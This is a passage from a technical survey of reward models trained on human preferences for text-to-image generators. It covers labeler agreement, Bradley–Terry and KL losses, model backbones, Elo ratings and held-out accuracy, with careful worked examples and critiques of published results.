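| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.2% |
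| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |

GLIDE was much weaker than Stable Diffusion 2.0, so almost everyone rejected its images. Agreement on comparisons between two versions of Stable Diffusion was 65.2%, about the same as in ImageReward, where all the images came from Stable Diffusion. The difference in agreement between the two datasets therefore seems to come mostly from the images rather than the labelers or their instructions.

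The weak generators appear only in the HPD v2 test set. For the four generators in the training set, agreement ranges from 62% to 66% and averages about 65%, so roughly one in three training comparisons between generated images would probably have gone the other way with a different labeler.

### Agreement on newer generators

Generators from 2025 and 2026 make fewer obvious errors, which leaves labelers with less to agree on. At the end of November, Arena (2026) rated the top two generators in its art category only 4 points apart. Under the standard Elo formula, the first would win 50.6% of its matches against the second. This shows how small the average difference in quality has become, though it doesn't measure agreement between people, since visitors vote on different images.

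In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional designers to judge posters, logos and other graphic designs generated by FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The designers worked in two groups of five, and everyone in a group judged the same images. For each prompt, they compared all six pairs of images and could not choose a tie.

Zhu and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts tau to the share of pairs put in the same order. For overall preference, the designers agreed on about 58% of comparisons. They agreed most on whether the lettering in the image matched the prompt (61%) and least on color harmony (55%). Agreement on spatial accuracy, the criterion closest to requested framing, was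 59%.

Zhu and colleagues calculated the same measure for the four best generators in HPD v2 and got 65%. The drop to 58% fits the idea that people agree less when images are closer in quality. But graphic design differs from the photographs and paintings in HPD v2, and designers may disagree more about it, so the drop can't all be attributed to the newer generators.

Agreement can also look much higher, depending on the images and on how researchers count ties. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs of images, each with one image from a generator trained with the paper's new rewards and one from a generator trained without them. When two labelers both chose an image rather than calling a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, where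 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The 83.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.68 if either image were equally likely to win, so ties probably account for much of the gap.

### Keeping only the clear cases

Developers who have several votes per pair can drop the pairs on which people disagree. Ma and colleagues excluded newly labeled pairs with a confidence below 0.95 when they trained HPSv3, though other passages in their paper give a threshold of 0.9 for the dataset itself.

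Ma and colleagues don't explain how they calculate confidence. It isn't the share of labelers who chose the winner, because one of their sample records has a confidence of 0.98 for 8 votes out of 9. If it were that share, 0.95 would require a unanimous vote, since a single dissenter among 19 labelers lowers the share to 94.7%. The 0.98 does match the probability of getting fewer than eight heads in nine coin flips. But the same calculation would give more than 0.999 for the other sample record, which has a confidence of 0.95 for what were probably 18 votes out of 19.

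The agreement filter favors easy comparisons, whatever formula it uses. In the heron example, image A has a misshapen leg and image B shows the bird from too far away. If 11 of 19 labelers choose B, the filter removes the pair, but it keeps a pair with one sharp heron and one blurred heron. The reward model then gets plenty of evidence about faults that nearly everyone rejects and little about whether a wrong viewpoint is worse than a misshapen leg. It will still score A and B, but without any evidence from the newly labeled data that people were divided.

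Ma and colleagues don't say how many pairs they dropped. The votes on designs in *TASTE* suggest that the number could be large for current generators. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of the pairs, and they split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. Random votes would have given 6%, 31% and 63%. Keeping only the unanimous pairs would have discarded more than four fifths of the data.

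*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) keeps a pair of edited images only if all five reviewers agree on the better one. *TIT-Score* has a looser rule for its 15 labelers. An image wins by strong consensus if at least eight labelers express a preference and at least 75% of those labelers choose it. Six votes can therefore be enough if two labelers prefer the other image and seven declare a tie.

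The HPD v2 training comparisons have only one label each, so they could not be filtered by votes. Ma and colleagues trained a filtering model on a hand-picked set of good comparisons and used it to select from HPD v2. The filter probably kept comparisons where the human choice matched its own scores. If so, the HPD v2 data used to train HPSv3 reflects the filter's scores as well as people's choices.

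### Carelessness, unclear instructions and taste

Labelers may split their votes because some clicked without looking, because they understood the task differently, or because they like different pictures. More labels help with careless clicks, since random mistakes tend to cancel out, and clearer instructions help when labelers read the task differently. Differences of taste remain even among careful people who understand the task, and averaging them produces a score that may suit nobody.

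The easiest way to find careless answers is to show the same person the same pair of images twice. People who often change their answers on pairs with an obvious winner aren't paying attention, but changes on near-ties mean much less. Comparing each labeler with the others also helps, as long as the dataset records who made each choice. In one of the groups that Zhu and colleagues studied, the same designer was one of the two who agreed least with each other on all five criteria. The other group had a similar outlier on three of its four criteria. Such a person could be careless or have unusual taste. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving their answers less weight or collecting a second round of labels instead of excluding them.

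Researchers can test whether the instructions are causing disagreement by changing the task and keeping the images. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) first asked people to rate images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from errors. Their ratings were far apart on 62.2% of the images. When people instead marked the faulty regions with a brush, they didn't disagree that much on any image. The two scales aren't quite comparable, so the fall to zero may exaggerate the improvement. But much of the original disagreement must have come from the vague rating scale, since people looking for the same errors largely agreed on where they were.

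Labelers generally agree more on questions of fact than on preferences. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), three people judged whether statements about an image were true, and all three gave the same answer 84.9% of the time. Agreement varied with the wording, from 88.3% for affirmative statements to 70.2% for negative ones.

If people's tastes really differ, information about a person should help predict which images they prefer. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 15 ratings for each of 5,077 images from Flux 2 and Nano Banana. They trained a model that uses information about the rater and tested it on pairs of images that people had ranked in opposite orders. A model of average taste predicts the same order for everyone, so it can do no better than 50% on such pairs. The personalized model was right 61.4% of the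 time for people whose earlier ratings were in its training data, and 55.2% for new people.

So some of the disagreement is stable taste, though 61.4% is a modest result. Maerten and colleagues also found that near-ties add a lot of noise. When they ignored pairs that a person had rated almost the same, their model's accuracy over all pairs rose to nearly 80%. Their results don't transfer directly to rankings, because people rated each image alone and only for its beauty. A preference for landscapes over portraits could affect those ratings, but not a comparison of two images of a heron.

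Zhu and colleagues tested whether labelers fall into camps with incompatible tastes. They counted cycles, where a majority prefers image A to B, another majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. With five people and four images, random rankings produce a cycle for 21% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues argue that rival camps would raise this rate and a weak common taste would lower it. They conclude that there were no camps, because the designers' rates were between 6% and 15%.

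That goes a little too far, because two camps in a group of five wouldn't produce a cycle. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the three win every vote. The finding of one outlier per group is better evidence against two camps, since a three-to-two split would look different. It is also compatible with what Maerten and colleagues found, because people can have predictable individual tastes without forming groups.

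These checks are impossible for most of the older data. The training comparisons in HPD v2 have one label each, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the public version of ImageReward doesn't record which labeler made which ranking. The second version of Pick-a-Pic includes user IDs, but Maerten and colleagues count only about two ratings per image.

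## Fitting a reward to the rankings

Training starts by splitting each ranking into pairwise comparisons. If a labeler ranks the four heron images B > C > A > D, then B beats three images, C beats two and A beats one, which makes six comparisons. In general, a ranking of k images without ties gives k(k − 1)/2. If B and C are tied, ImageReward's training data leaves out that pair and keeps the other five.

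If every comparison has equal weight, long rankings influence the reward model more than short ones, and a prompt with 32 comparisons has more than five times the influence of a prompt with six. Pick-a-Pic has a similar imbalance because a few popular prompts supply over a third of its comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues correct for this by weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so a prompt with 100 comparisons counts about as much as a prompt with one.

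### The Bradley–Terry loss

If r is an image's score, the Bradley–Terry probability is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function σ gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice.

Suppose image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives A a 0.69 probability of being chosen. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

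| Gap between the scores | Probability for the higher-scored image | Loss if the labeler chose it | Loss if the labeler chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. For each comparison, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap equals the probability the model gave to the image the labeler rejected. In the example, that is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 0.69 if the labeler chose B. Surprising choices therefore change the scores most, and a careless click on the wrong image is usually surprising.

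The loss never reaches zero, so a model can always lower it by widening the score gaps on comparisons it already gets right. A large network can do this by memorizing its training images. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward overfit quickly and got better results when they froze some of the network's layers.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, reports that two assumptions behind Bradley–Terry fail in practice. One is that only the difference between scores matters. The other is that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle like the ones Zhu and colleagues looked for among designers. The model also fixes how strong the preference for A over C must be, given the other two. If A beats B with probability 0.69 and B beats C with probability 0.69,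 each score gap is about 0.8. The gap between A and C is then about 1.6, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.83, however often people choose A over C.

### Another way to write the same loss

PickScore and HPS v2 use a loss that looks different. It starts from a target for each pair of images, which is [1, 0] if the labeler chose the first image and [0, 1] if the labeler chose the second. The model's prediction for the first image is

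q₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and q₂ is 1 − q₁. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the target p:

L = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s₁) gives q₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. With the target [1, 0], the second term of the loss is zero, so the loss is −ln q₁, which is again 0.37 for scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

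Ma and colleagues give this proof in the supplement to HPSv3. One line mistakenly subtracts the winner's score from the loser's inside the sigmoid, instead of the reverse, but the conclusion is right. The proof also weakens an argument in the main paper, which criticizes earlier models for optimizing KL divergence directly and so overlooking inconsistent labels. If the two losses are the same, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has that problem too.

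The KL form does have the advantage of allowing targets other than a clear win. Kirstain and colleagues encode a tie as [0.5, 0.5]. The loss is then zero when the two scores are equal and 0.08 when they are 1.2 and 0.4, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. Wu and colleagues use only [1, 0] and [0, 1] for HPS v2, because their labelers couldn't declare ties. The same formula would also work with a target of [0.6, 0.4] for a pair on which ten labelers split six to four.

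### What CLIP can represent about a prompt

The loss depends only on the scores, so developers can use any network that produces one. PickScore and HPS v2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. CLIP has separate encoders for text and images, and the score is the inner product of their two vectors times a learned constant:

s = T × (prompt vector · image vector)

The constant is necessary because CLIP's similarity lies between −1 and 1. Without it, the gap between two scores could not exceed 2, so the predicted probability could not exceed about 0.88.

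Fine-tuning changes CLIP fairly little. Both models trained for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, and the total of 512,000 is less than one pass through either dataset. Kirstain and colleagues trained their model in under an hour on eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues updated only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. Much of what these reward models can recognize in a picture must therefore come from CLIP's original training on captions.

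CLIP encodes the image without access to the prompt. If the image vector doesn't record that the viewer is looking up at the heron, no prompt can recover that information. The text vector can lose information too. Su and colleagues refer to a well-documented "bag-of-words effect", in which encoders like CLIP's register the words in a sentence but not how they fit together, so "a heron watching a frog" and "a frog watching a heron" may get almost the same vector.

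An inner product also makes it easy for a reward model to learn to favor certain images regardless of the prompt. Su and colleagues split any reward into an image's average score over many prompts and a remainder that depends on how well the image matches the particular prompt. For CLIP, the average score is T times the inner product of the image vector and the average prompt vector. If training shifts every prompt vector slightly toward vivid color, vivid images score higher under every prompt, including one that asks for a faded photograph.

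### BLIP, vision-language models and generators

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, another model of images and text, after it did better than CLIP in their preliminary tests. ImageReward combines image and text features through cross-attention, which lets each word's representation draw on particular regions of the image. For example, "heron" can draw on the region with the bird, and "watercolor" on the texture of the whole picture. A small network turns the combined features into a score. This design can represent conditions that are hard to express with an inner product, such as rewarding beautiful light only if the bird is a heron, though whether it learns them depends on the comparisons used to train it.

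HPSv3 uses a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The prompt and the image pass through many layers together, and a small output network turns the result into a score. Ma and colleagues identify the model as Qwen2-VL with seven billion parameters. Su and colleagues describe it as the later Qwen2.5-VL, but Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3, so their account is more likely to be right. A vision-language model has usually learned to answer questions about pictures, so it starts with some ability to count objects and judge where they are, though preference training can weaken that ability.

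The reward model that Ban and colleagues trained on Arena votes has the same basic design but is larger. It adds a single linear layer to Qwen3.6-27B and uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. During training, they slightly altered the brightness, contrast and color of every image and added faint noise to make the score less sensitive to such details. They describe the score as a measure of overall preference that doesn't explicitly check prompt adherence.

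*DiT-Reward* (2026) uses an image generator as the backbone instead. A generator must connect words with pictures to draw what a prompt describes, and the reward model reuses the internal features it learned for this. The generator has only learned to process noisy images, so the method uses a slightly noisy version of each image. The loss is again Bradley–Terry.

### The uncertainty-aware loss in HPSv3

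An ordinary reward model gives an image one score. To account for labelers' errors and doubts, Ma and colleagues had HPSv3 predict two numbers, the mean and the spread of a bell curve of possible scores. They calculate the probability that image A beats image B by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over every possible pair of scores, giving more weight to more likely pairs. The loss is still −ln of the probability the model gives to the labeler's choice.

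Suppose the mean scores are again 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. With no spread, the predicted probability that the labeler chooses A is 0.69. It falls to about 0.64 if both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.57 if both have a standard deviation of 3. A wider spread reduces the loss from a wrong prediction. With a standard deviation of 1, the loss drops from 1.17 to about 1.03 if the labeler chooses B, but rises from 0.37 to about 0.44 if the labeler chooses A. The model can thus lower its total loss by widening the spread for images whose results are hard to predict.

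The spread isn't a direct measure of how much people disagree. A single comparison can't separate a wide spread from a small gap, since a gap of 0.58 with no spread also gives a probability of 0.64. The model also assigns a spread to each image and its prompt, not to each pair of images. If people are divided between a heron with a misshapen leg and one seen from a distance, widening the spread for the first also lowers the predicted probability that it beats a badly blurred heron, even though nearly everyone prefers it to the blurred one. Ma and colleagues removed the newly labeled pairs on which people were most divided, so the model had to learn uncertainty mostly from other data.

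In Ma and colleagues' own test, the new loss raised accuracy only slightly, by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four test sets with the same backbone. Their benchmark gives each generator a single score, presumably based on the means, so anyone comparing generators by those scores doesn't see the spread.

### Reward models that answer in words

Generative reward models write their judgment as text or derive it from the probability they give a word. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to write either a rating for one image or a sentence stating which of two images is better. The researchers trained it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which rewards a high probability for each correct word of the answer. They took part of the training data from the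 Human Preference Dataset and counted the image with more votes as the winner, so a six-to-four vote produced the same training sentence as a unanimous one.

A model that compares two images directly doesn't need to score either one, so its choices can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. That is useful if people's choices do too, but it makes it harder to pick the best of 64 images. UnifiedReward can both compare and rate images. Wang and colleagues first use it to compare images in pairs, then use its ratings to find the best of the winners and the worst of the losers.

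*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from HPS v2, asks a vision-language model "Is image 2 better than image 1?" and uses the probability that the answer begins with "yes" as the reward. The input also includes written instructions. The paper's example instructions for prompt adherence list consistency of objects, accuracy of lettering, consistency of style and relevance of the surroundings. Like the instructions for human labelers, they don't list viewpoint.

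RewardDance is also trained to explain its verdicts, using explanations written by a stronger model. Some training examples put the explanation before the verdict, and others put it after. When RewardDance is used to train a generator, the verdict comes first because that is faster. The model therefore produces the reward before it writes any explanation, so the explanation may be a plausible story about the score and not the reason for it. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques on several dimensions before giving its scores, so the critiques can at least influence the scores.

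Replacing the reward model's usual output layer, which gives a score, with the probability of "yes" made only a modest difference in the RewardDance experiments. When people checked whether images from the trained generators matched 240 prompts, the change raised the result from 70.8 to 71.6 out of 100 for one generator and from 80.7 to 81.0 for another. Giving the reward model a second image for comparison brought the results to 73.0 and 81.6. Training on explanations added another two points for the second generator, so the extra information in the input and training data probably mattered more than the form of the answer.

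Some of these models still use Bradley–Terry. RewardDance has a variant that judges one image at a time, and Wu and colleagues train it mainly with the Bradley–Terry loss. Su and colleagues tried something similar, using the probability of "yes" as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model kept more of its visual understanding but fitted human choices less well. Part of the reason is that two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the model could never give an image more than about a 73% chance of being preferred, even when it was clearly the better one.

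### Scores for different prompts have no common zero

Suppose a reward model scores two heron images 1.2 and 0.4, and two teapot images 0.3 and −0.5. Now add 5 to both teapot scores. The gap between the teapots is still 0.8, so the predicted probability and the loss are the same as before. In general, for any function f of the prompt c alone,

[r(c, A) + f(c)] − [r(c, B) + f(c)] = r(c, A) − r(c, B)

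*From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, depends on it. The derivation writes the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt and would be hard to compute. That term cancels when two answers are compared, because both have the same prompt.

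The comparisons therefore can't show whether the best heron is a better picture than the best teapot. A trained network will still score both, but the difference between the scores depends on the network's starting point and how it generalizes. A rule such as "show the user only images that score above 10" has no basis in the comparisons.

Comparing generators on the same prompts avoids the problem, because f(c) adds the same amount to every generator's average. The problem remains when comparing one generator's scores across different prompts. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the generator Kolors averages 11.79 on characters and 9.87 on design. Kolors may be better at characters than at design, or HPSv3 may give higher scores to all images made from prompts about characters.

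These offsets can also matter in training. Ban and colleagues divide each type of reward by its spread over a batch with many prompts, then subtract the average reward of images from the same prompt. The subtraction removes f(c), but large differences between prompts have already widened the spread used in the division, so the preference reward has less weight relative to their other rewards.

Absolute ratings can supply a common zero, as long as raters use the scale consistently across prompts. UnifiedReward trains partly on such ratings. The single-image version of RewardDance adds a small second loss that pushes preferred images toward "yes" and rejected ones toward "no". This sets a zero, but an arbitrary one, because the preferred image is pushed toward "yes" even when both images are bad.

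### A small gap can mean a divided public

If 60% of people prefer image A and 40% prefer image B, the average loss is

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d))

where d is the gap between the scores. It is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. One undecided person who chooses A six times out of ten gives exactly the same result.

The two situations call for different responses. The undecided person would be content with either image. In the divided public, 60% may insist on a heron with sound legs while 40% insist on the view from below, so always showing A would disappoint the 40%. The gap between the scores is not enough to tell the two situations apart. A tie in Pick-a-Pic is ambiguous in the same way, because its target of [0.5, 0.5] pulls the scores together just as one vote for each image would.

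The reward gap between two images also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that Bradley–Terry gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. If nine people in ten slightly prefer an image for its warmer light, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If three in four strongly prefer an image because the other has a severe fault, the gap is only ln 3, or about 1.1.

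*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) criticizes reward models that assume one set of preferences and score every image with a single global function. Its proposed model adapts its criteria to the prompt and the images. This should help when a logo and a landscape need different standards, but it doesn't resolve cases where two people disagree about the same pair of images.

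### One number for every criterion

A reward model can give a score of 1.2 to an image that matches the prompt very well but has dull light, or to one with beautiful light but the wrong viewpoint. The loss depends only on the total score, so training doesn't require the model to distinguish these cases. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoRubric-T2I* that because reward models compress several dimensions into one score, they may overlook specific faults, such as the wrong number of objects or a violated spatial relation. They propose scoring written criteria separately.

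The labels don't record why people preferred an image, and more comparisons help only if they separate the possible reasons. For instance, if every prompt asks for a close-up heron, the reward model can't learn whether people prefer the requested view or just a large, sharp bird. Prompts that ask for a distant heron would help distinguish the two.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating applies the Bradley–Terry idea to generators, with one score for each generator instead of one for each image. Under the usual formula, generator A beats generator B with probability

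P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

where R is the rating. Using 10 and 400 in place of e only changes the units. One unit of Bradley–Terry score is about 174 Elo points, so a gap of 0.8 becomes 139 points and still means a probability of 0.69.

Chess ratings change after every game by a constant times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. If the same rule is applied to image generators with a constant of 32, a generator with a predicted 0.69 probability of winning gains about 10 points if it wins and loses about 22 if it doesn't. These changes are proportional to the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the rating gap. A leaderboard can also fit ratings to all its votes at once by minimizing that loss.

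Ban and colleagues report that their training raised the Arena rating of the generator FLUX.2-dev from 1132.8 to 1202.1. A 69-point lead means the new version should win about 60% of its matches against the old one. Each rating has a margin of 13 or 14 points, so if the errors are independent, the plausible range is roughly 57% to 62%, which is above the 50% expected if the versions were equally good. A 60% win rate doesn't show whether the new version is slightly better on most prompts or much better on some and worse on others.

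Researchers who use a reward model to compare generators can get different winners from average scores and from Elo. Suppose generator A beats generator B by 0.2 on six prompts and loses by 1.0 on the other four. A wins 60% of the matches, so it gets the higher Elo rating, but its average score is 0.28 lower. Elo ignores the size of each win. The average counts a gap of 1.0 five times as much as a gap of 0.2, although the gaps don't measure how strongly people prefer one image to the other.

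## Measuring accuracy on comparisons the model has not seen

Researchers usually check a new reward model by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which it scores the labeler's choice higher. Without ties, random guessing would get 50%.

Developers should separate training and test data by prompt. In Pick-a-Pic, for example, one image may win ten comparisons in a row. If nine of those are in the training data, the tenth mostly tests whether the model remembers the image. Kirstain and colleagues avoided this by keeping 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, out of training. They took one comparison from each prompt and used 500 to choose settings and the other 500 for the final test.

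*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example of how overlap with training data can inflate accuracy. In a benchmark for models that judge written answers about images, 326 of the 1,247 pairs also appear in a training set called RLAIF-V. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, while models not trained on it got 60% to 64%. On the other 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models did no better than the rest.

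On a test of 500 comparisons, an accuracy around 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. ImageReward's test has 6,399 comparisons, but they come from only 466 prompts, so they provide less evidence than 6,399 independent comparisons would. Xu and colleagues also took these prompts from those annotated by labelers who agreed with the researchers more often than others did, so the test labels are probably more consistent than the training labels.

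### The results from 2023

ImageReward's scores matched the labeler's choice in 65.1% of its test comparisons, compared with 54.8% for CLIP and 57.4% for an aesthetic predictor that scores images without using the prompt. A version of CLIP that Xu and colleagues trained on the same human rankings reached 63.0%, so most of ImageReward's gain over CLIP came from the rankings. With BLIP as the backbone, training on rankings for about 8,000 prompts instead of about 1,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

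The introduction to the ImageReward paper gives a much larger improvement over CLIP, 38.6%. This seems to come from a different experiment, in which people compared images that the two models had selected from a larger set. ImageReward's selections won 69.3% of the time and lost 30.7%, a difference of 38.6 points.

PickScore reached 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random choice. Random choice gets more than 50% because of the way Kirstain and colleagues score ties. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer and half a point if either the prediction or the answer is a tie, but not both. Suppose a share t of the users' answers are ties. A model that flips a coin and never predicts a tie gets half a point on average whatever the answer, so it scores 50%. A model that always predicts a tie gets

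0.5 × (1 − t) + 1 × t = 0.5 + t/2

Each model has a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as a tie, and Kirstain and colleagues set it to maximize accuracy on the validation data. For a random model, the best threshold counts every comparison as a tie. Its score of 56.8% then implies that t is about 13.6%. The beauty predictor also scored 56.8%, perhaps because its best threshold also counted every comparison as a tie.

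PickScore's 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test is therefore 13.7 points above chance, and ImageReward's 65.1% on its own test is 15.1 points above. The larger margin doesn't make ImageReward the better model, since the tests use different images and labelers. ImageReward scored 61.1% on the Pick-a-Pic test.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", but the human experts it outperformed were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who judged images for prompts other people had written. The experts couldn't know, for example, whether a user who typed "a heron" wanted one in flight. PickScore didn't have this information either, but it was trained on more than half a million comparisons that show what users of the application tend to pick. Nobody tested whether the users themselves would make the same choice twice.

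Even this narrower claim is uncertain, because the lead over the experts is 2.5 points on 500 comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues report an error of 0.142 for PickScore, but that covers only the variation between three training runs and doesn't include the chance variation from which comparisons were in the test. The models also had tie thresholds tuned to the scoring rule, while the experts decided for themselves when to call a tie.

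### How accurate a reward model could be

Labelers disagree, so no reward model can match every label. A model's accuracy can still be higher than the rate at which two labelers agree with each other, which is 65.3% in ImageReward.

Assume that two labelers choose independently and have the same probability m of choosing the more popular image in a pair, where m is between 0.5 and 1. They agree if both choose the popular image or both choose the other one:

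agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

A model does best by always picking the image most labelers prefer, which matches a single label with probability m. If m is 0.8, two labelers agree 68% of the time, but the best model matches a label 80% of the time because, unlike a second labeler, it never picks the less popular image.

In a real dataset m varies from pair to pair, so an average agreement of 65.3% gives only a range for the best possible accuracy. The lower bound comes from subtracting agreement from accuracy on one pair:

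m − [m² + (1 − m)²] = (2m − 1)(1 − m)

This is never negative when m is between 0.5 and 1, so the best accuracy is at least 65.3%. It is exactly 65.3% if m is either 1 or 0.5 on every pair. People would then be unanimous on about 31% of pairs and choose at random on the other 69%.

For the upper bound, rewrite the agreement formula as

agreement = 0.5 + 2(m − 0.5)²

The average of (m − 0.5)² is then (0.653 − 0.5)/2, or 0.0765. An average can't be larger than the square root of the average square, so the average of m is at most 0.5 + √0.0765, or 0.777. The best accuracy reaches this limit of 77.7% if m is the same on every pair, with people always split about 78 to 22.

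ImageReward's 65.1% could therefore be close to the best possible score or more than 12 points below it. Ma and colleagues report that a later model, MPS, scores 67.5% on the same test, so ImageReward could probably have scored somewhat higher. The bounds are approximate for this test because Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 40 other prompts.

Several votes on each pair help to narrow the range. Zhu and colleagues' designers, who voted in groups of five, agreed on about 58% of pairs. That puts the best accuracy on a single designer's choices between 58% and 69%. The two extreme cases predict different splits of the votes:

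| Split of five votes | Actual share of pairs | If m is the same on every pair | If every pair is unanimous or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% |

The actual votes are closer to the case where m is the same on every pair, so the limit for these designs is probably nearer 69%.

A model given the labeler's identity can use that person's taste to exceed the limit for an average labeler. Majority votes are also easier to predict than single votes if most pairs have an image that most people prefer. If m is 0.777 on every pair, the majority of nine labelers picks the popular image about 97% of the time. But if the disagreement comes from pairs on which people choose at random, adding votes doesn't make the result more predictable.

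### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 design separately on each of three older datasets and tested each version on all three and on HPDv3. The last row of the table gives the results for the full HPSv3 model.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
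| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Full HPSv3 mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Among the models trained on a single dataset, each does best on the test from its own dataset. On the Pick-a-Pic test, the model trained on ImageReward scores 6.2 points lower than the one trained on Pick-a-Pic, but on the HPD v2 test, only about 2 points separate the three models.

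The full model scores highest in every column, and Ma and colleagues conclude from this that HPDv3 gives the best supervision. But the full model's training data also includes comparisons from ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, so the bottom row doesn't measure transfer from HPDv3 to the older datasets. Measuring that transfer would require a model trained only on the new HPDv3 labels.

HPD v2 contains many comparisons between strong and weak generators, and almost any sensible measure of quality gets those right. The beauty predictor scores 76.8% on HPD v2 without using the prompt, while CLIP, which compares the image with the prompt, scores 65.1%. The high transfer to HPD v2 therefore doesn't show that the datasets share the same criteria. Two reward models could both score above 80% and still rank an image with a misshapen leg and one with the wrong viewpoint in opposite orders.

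Poor transfer between datasets is also hard to interpret. If two sets of instructions led labelers to opposite choices on 10% of pairs, a model that perfectly reproduced the choices under one set would score only 90% under the other, and its errors would come from having learned the first set correctly. But the datasets also differ in prompts, generators and labelers, and we can't separate the effects of these differences using these table entries alone.

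### Ranking whole generators

A reward model with modest accuracy on individual pairs can still rank generators well, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 60% of prompts, and the reward model matches the human choice 65% of the time, with errors unrelated to the generator. It will then score A higher on 53% of prompts. Over 1,000 independent prompts, A will come out ahead about 97% of the time. But if the reward model ranks B first because it overscores a glossy look that only B has, adding prompts makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

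Xu and colleagues tested this with six generators and 100 prompts. Each generator made ten images per prompt, and the researchers ranked the generators by the best image from each. The order by average ImageReward score matched the human order, giving a Spearman correlation of 1.00 on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. CLIP's correlation was 0.60.

Six generators are too few to show that ImageReward works in general. Only one of the 720 possible orders matches the human ranking exactly, so ImageReward's match is unlikely to be pure luck. But about one random order in eight would do at least as well as CLIP's 0.60, so the test provides little evidence about weaker measures. Some differences were also easy to detect, since CogView 2 won only 74 comparisons while the other five generators each won between 340 and 507. The top two average ImageReward scores were close,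 at 0.261 for Openjourney and 0.246 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and swapping those two generators would have lowered the correlation to 0.94.

Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 user choices to compute Elo ratings for 45 versions of four base generators with different guidance scales. PickScore's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.67 for HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. This is better evidence than a ranking of six, but the 45 versions are not independent because they come from only four generators. PickScore had also trained on choices from the same application.

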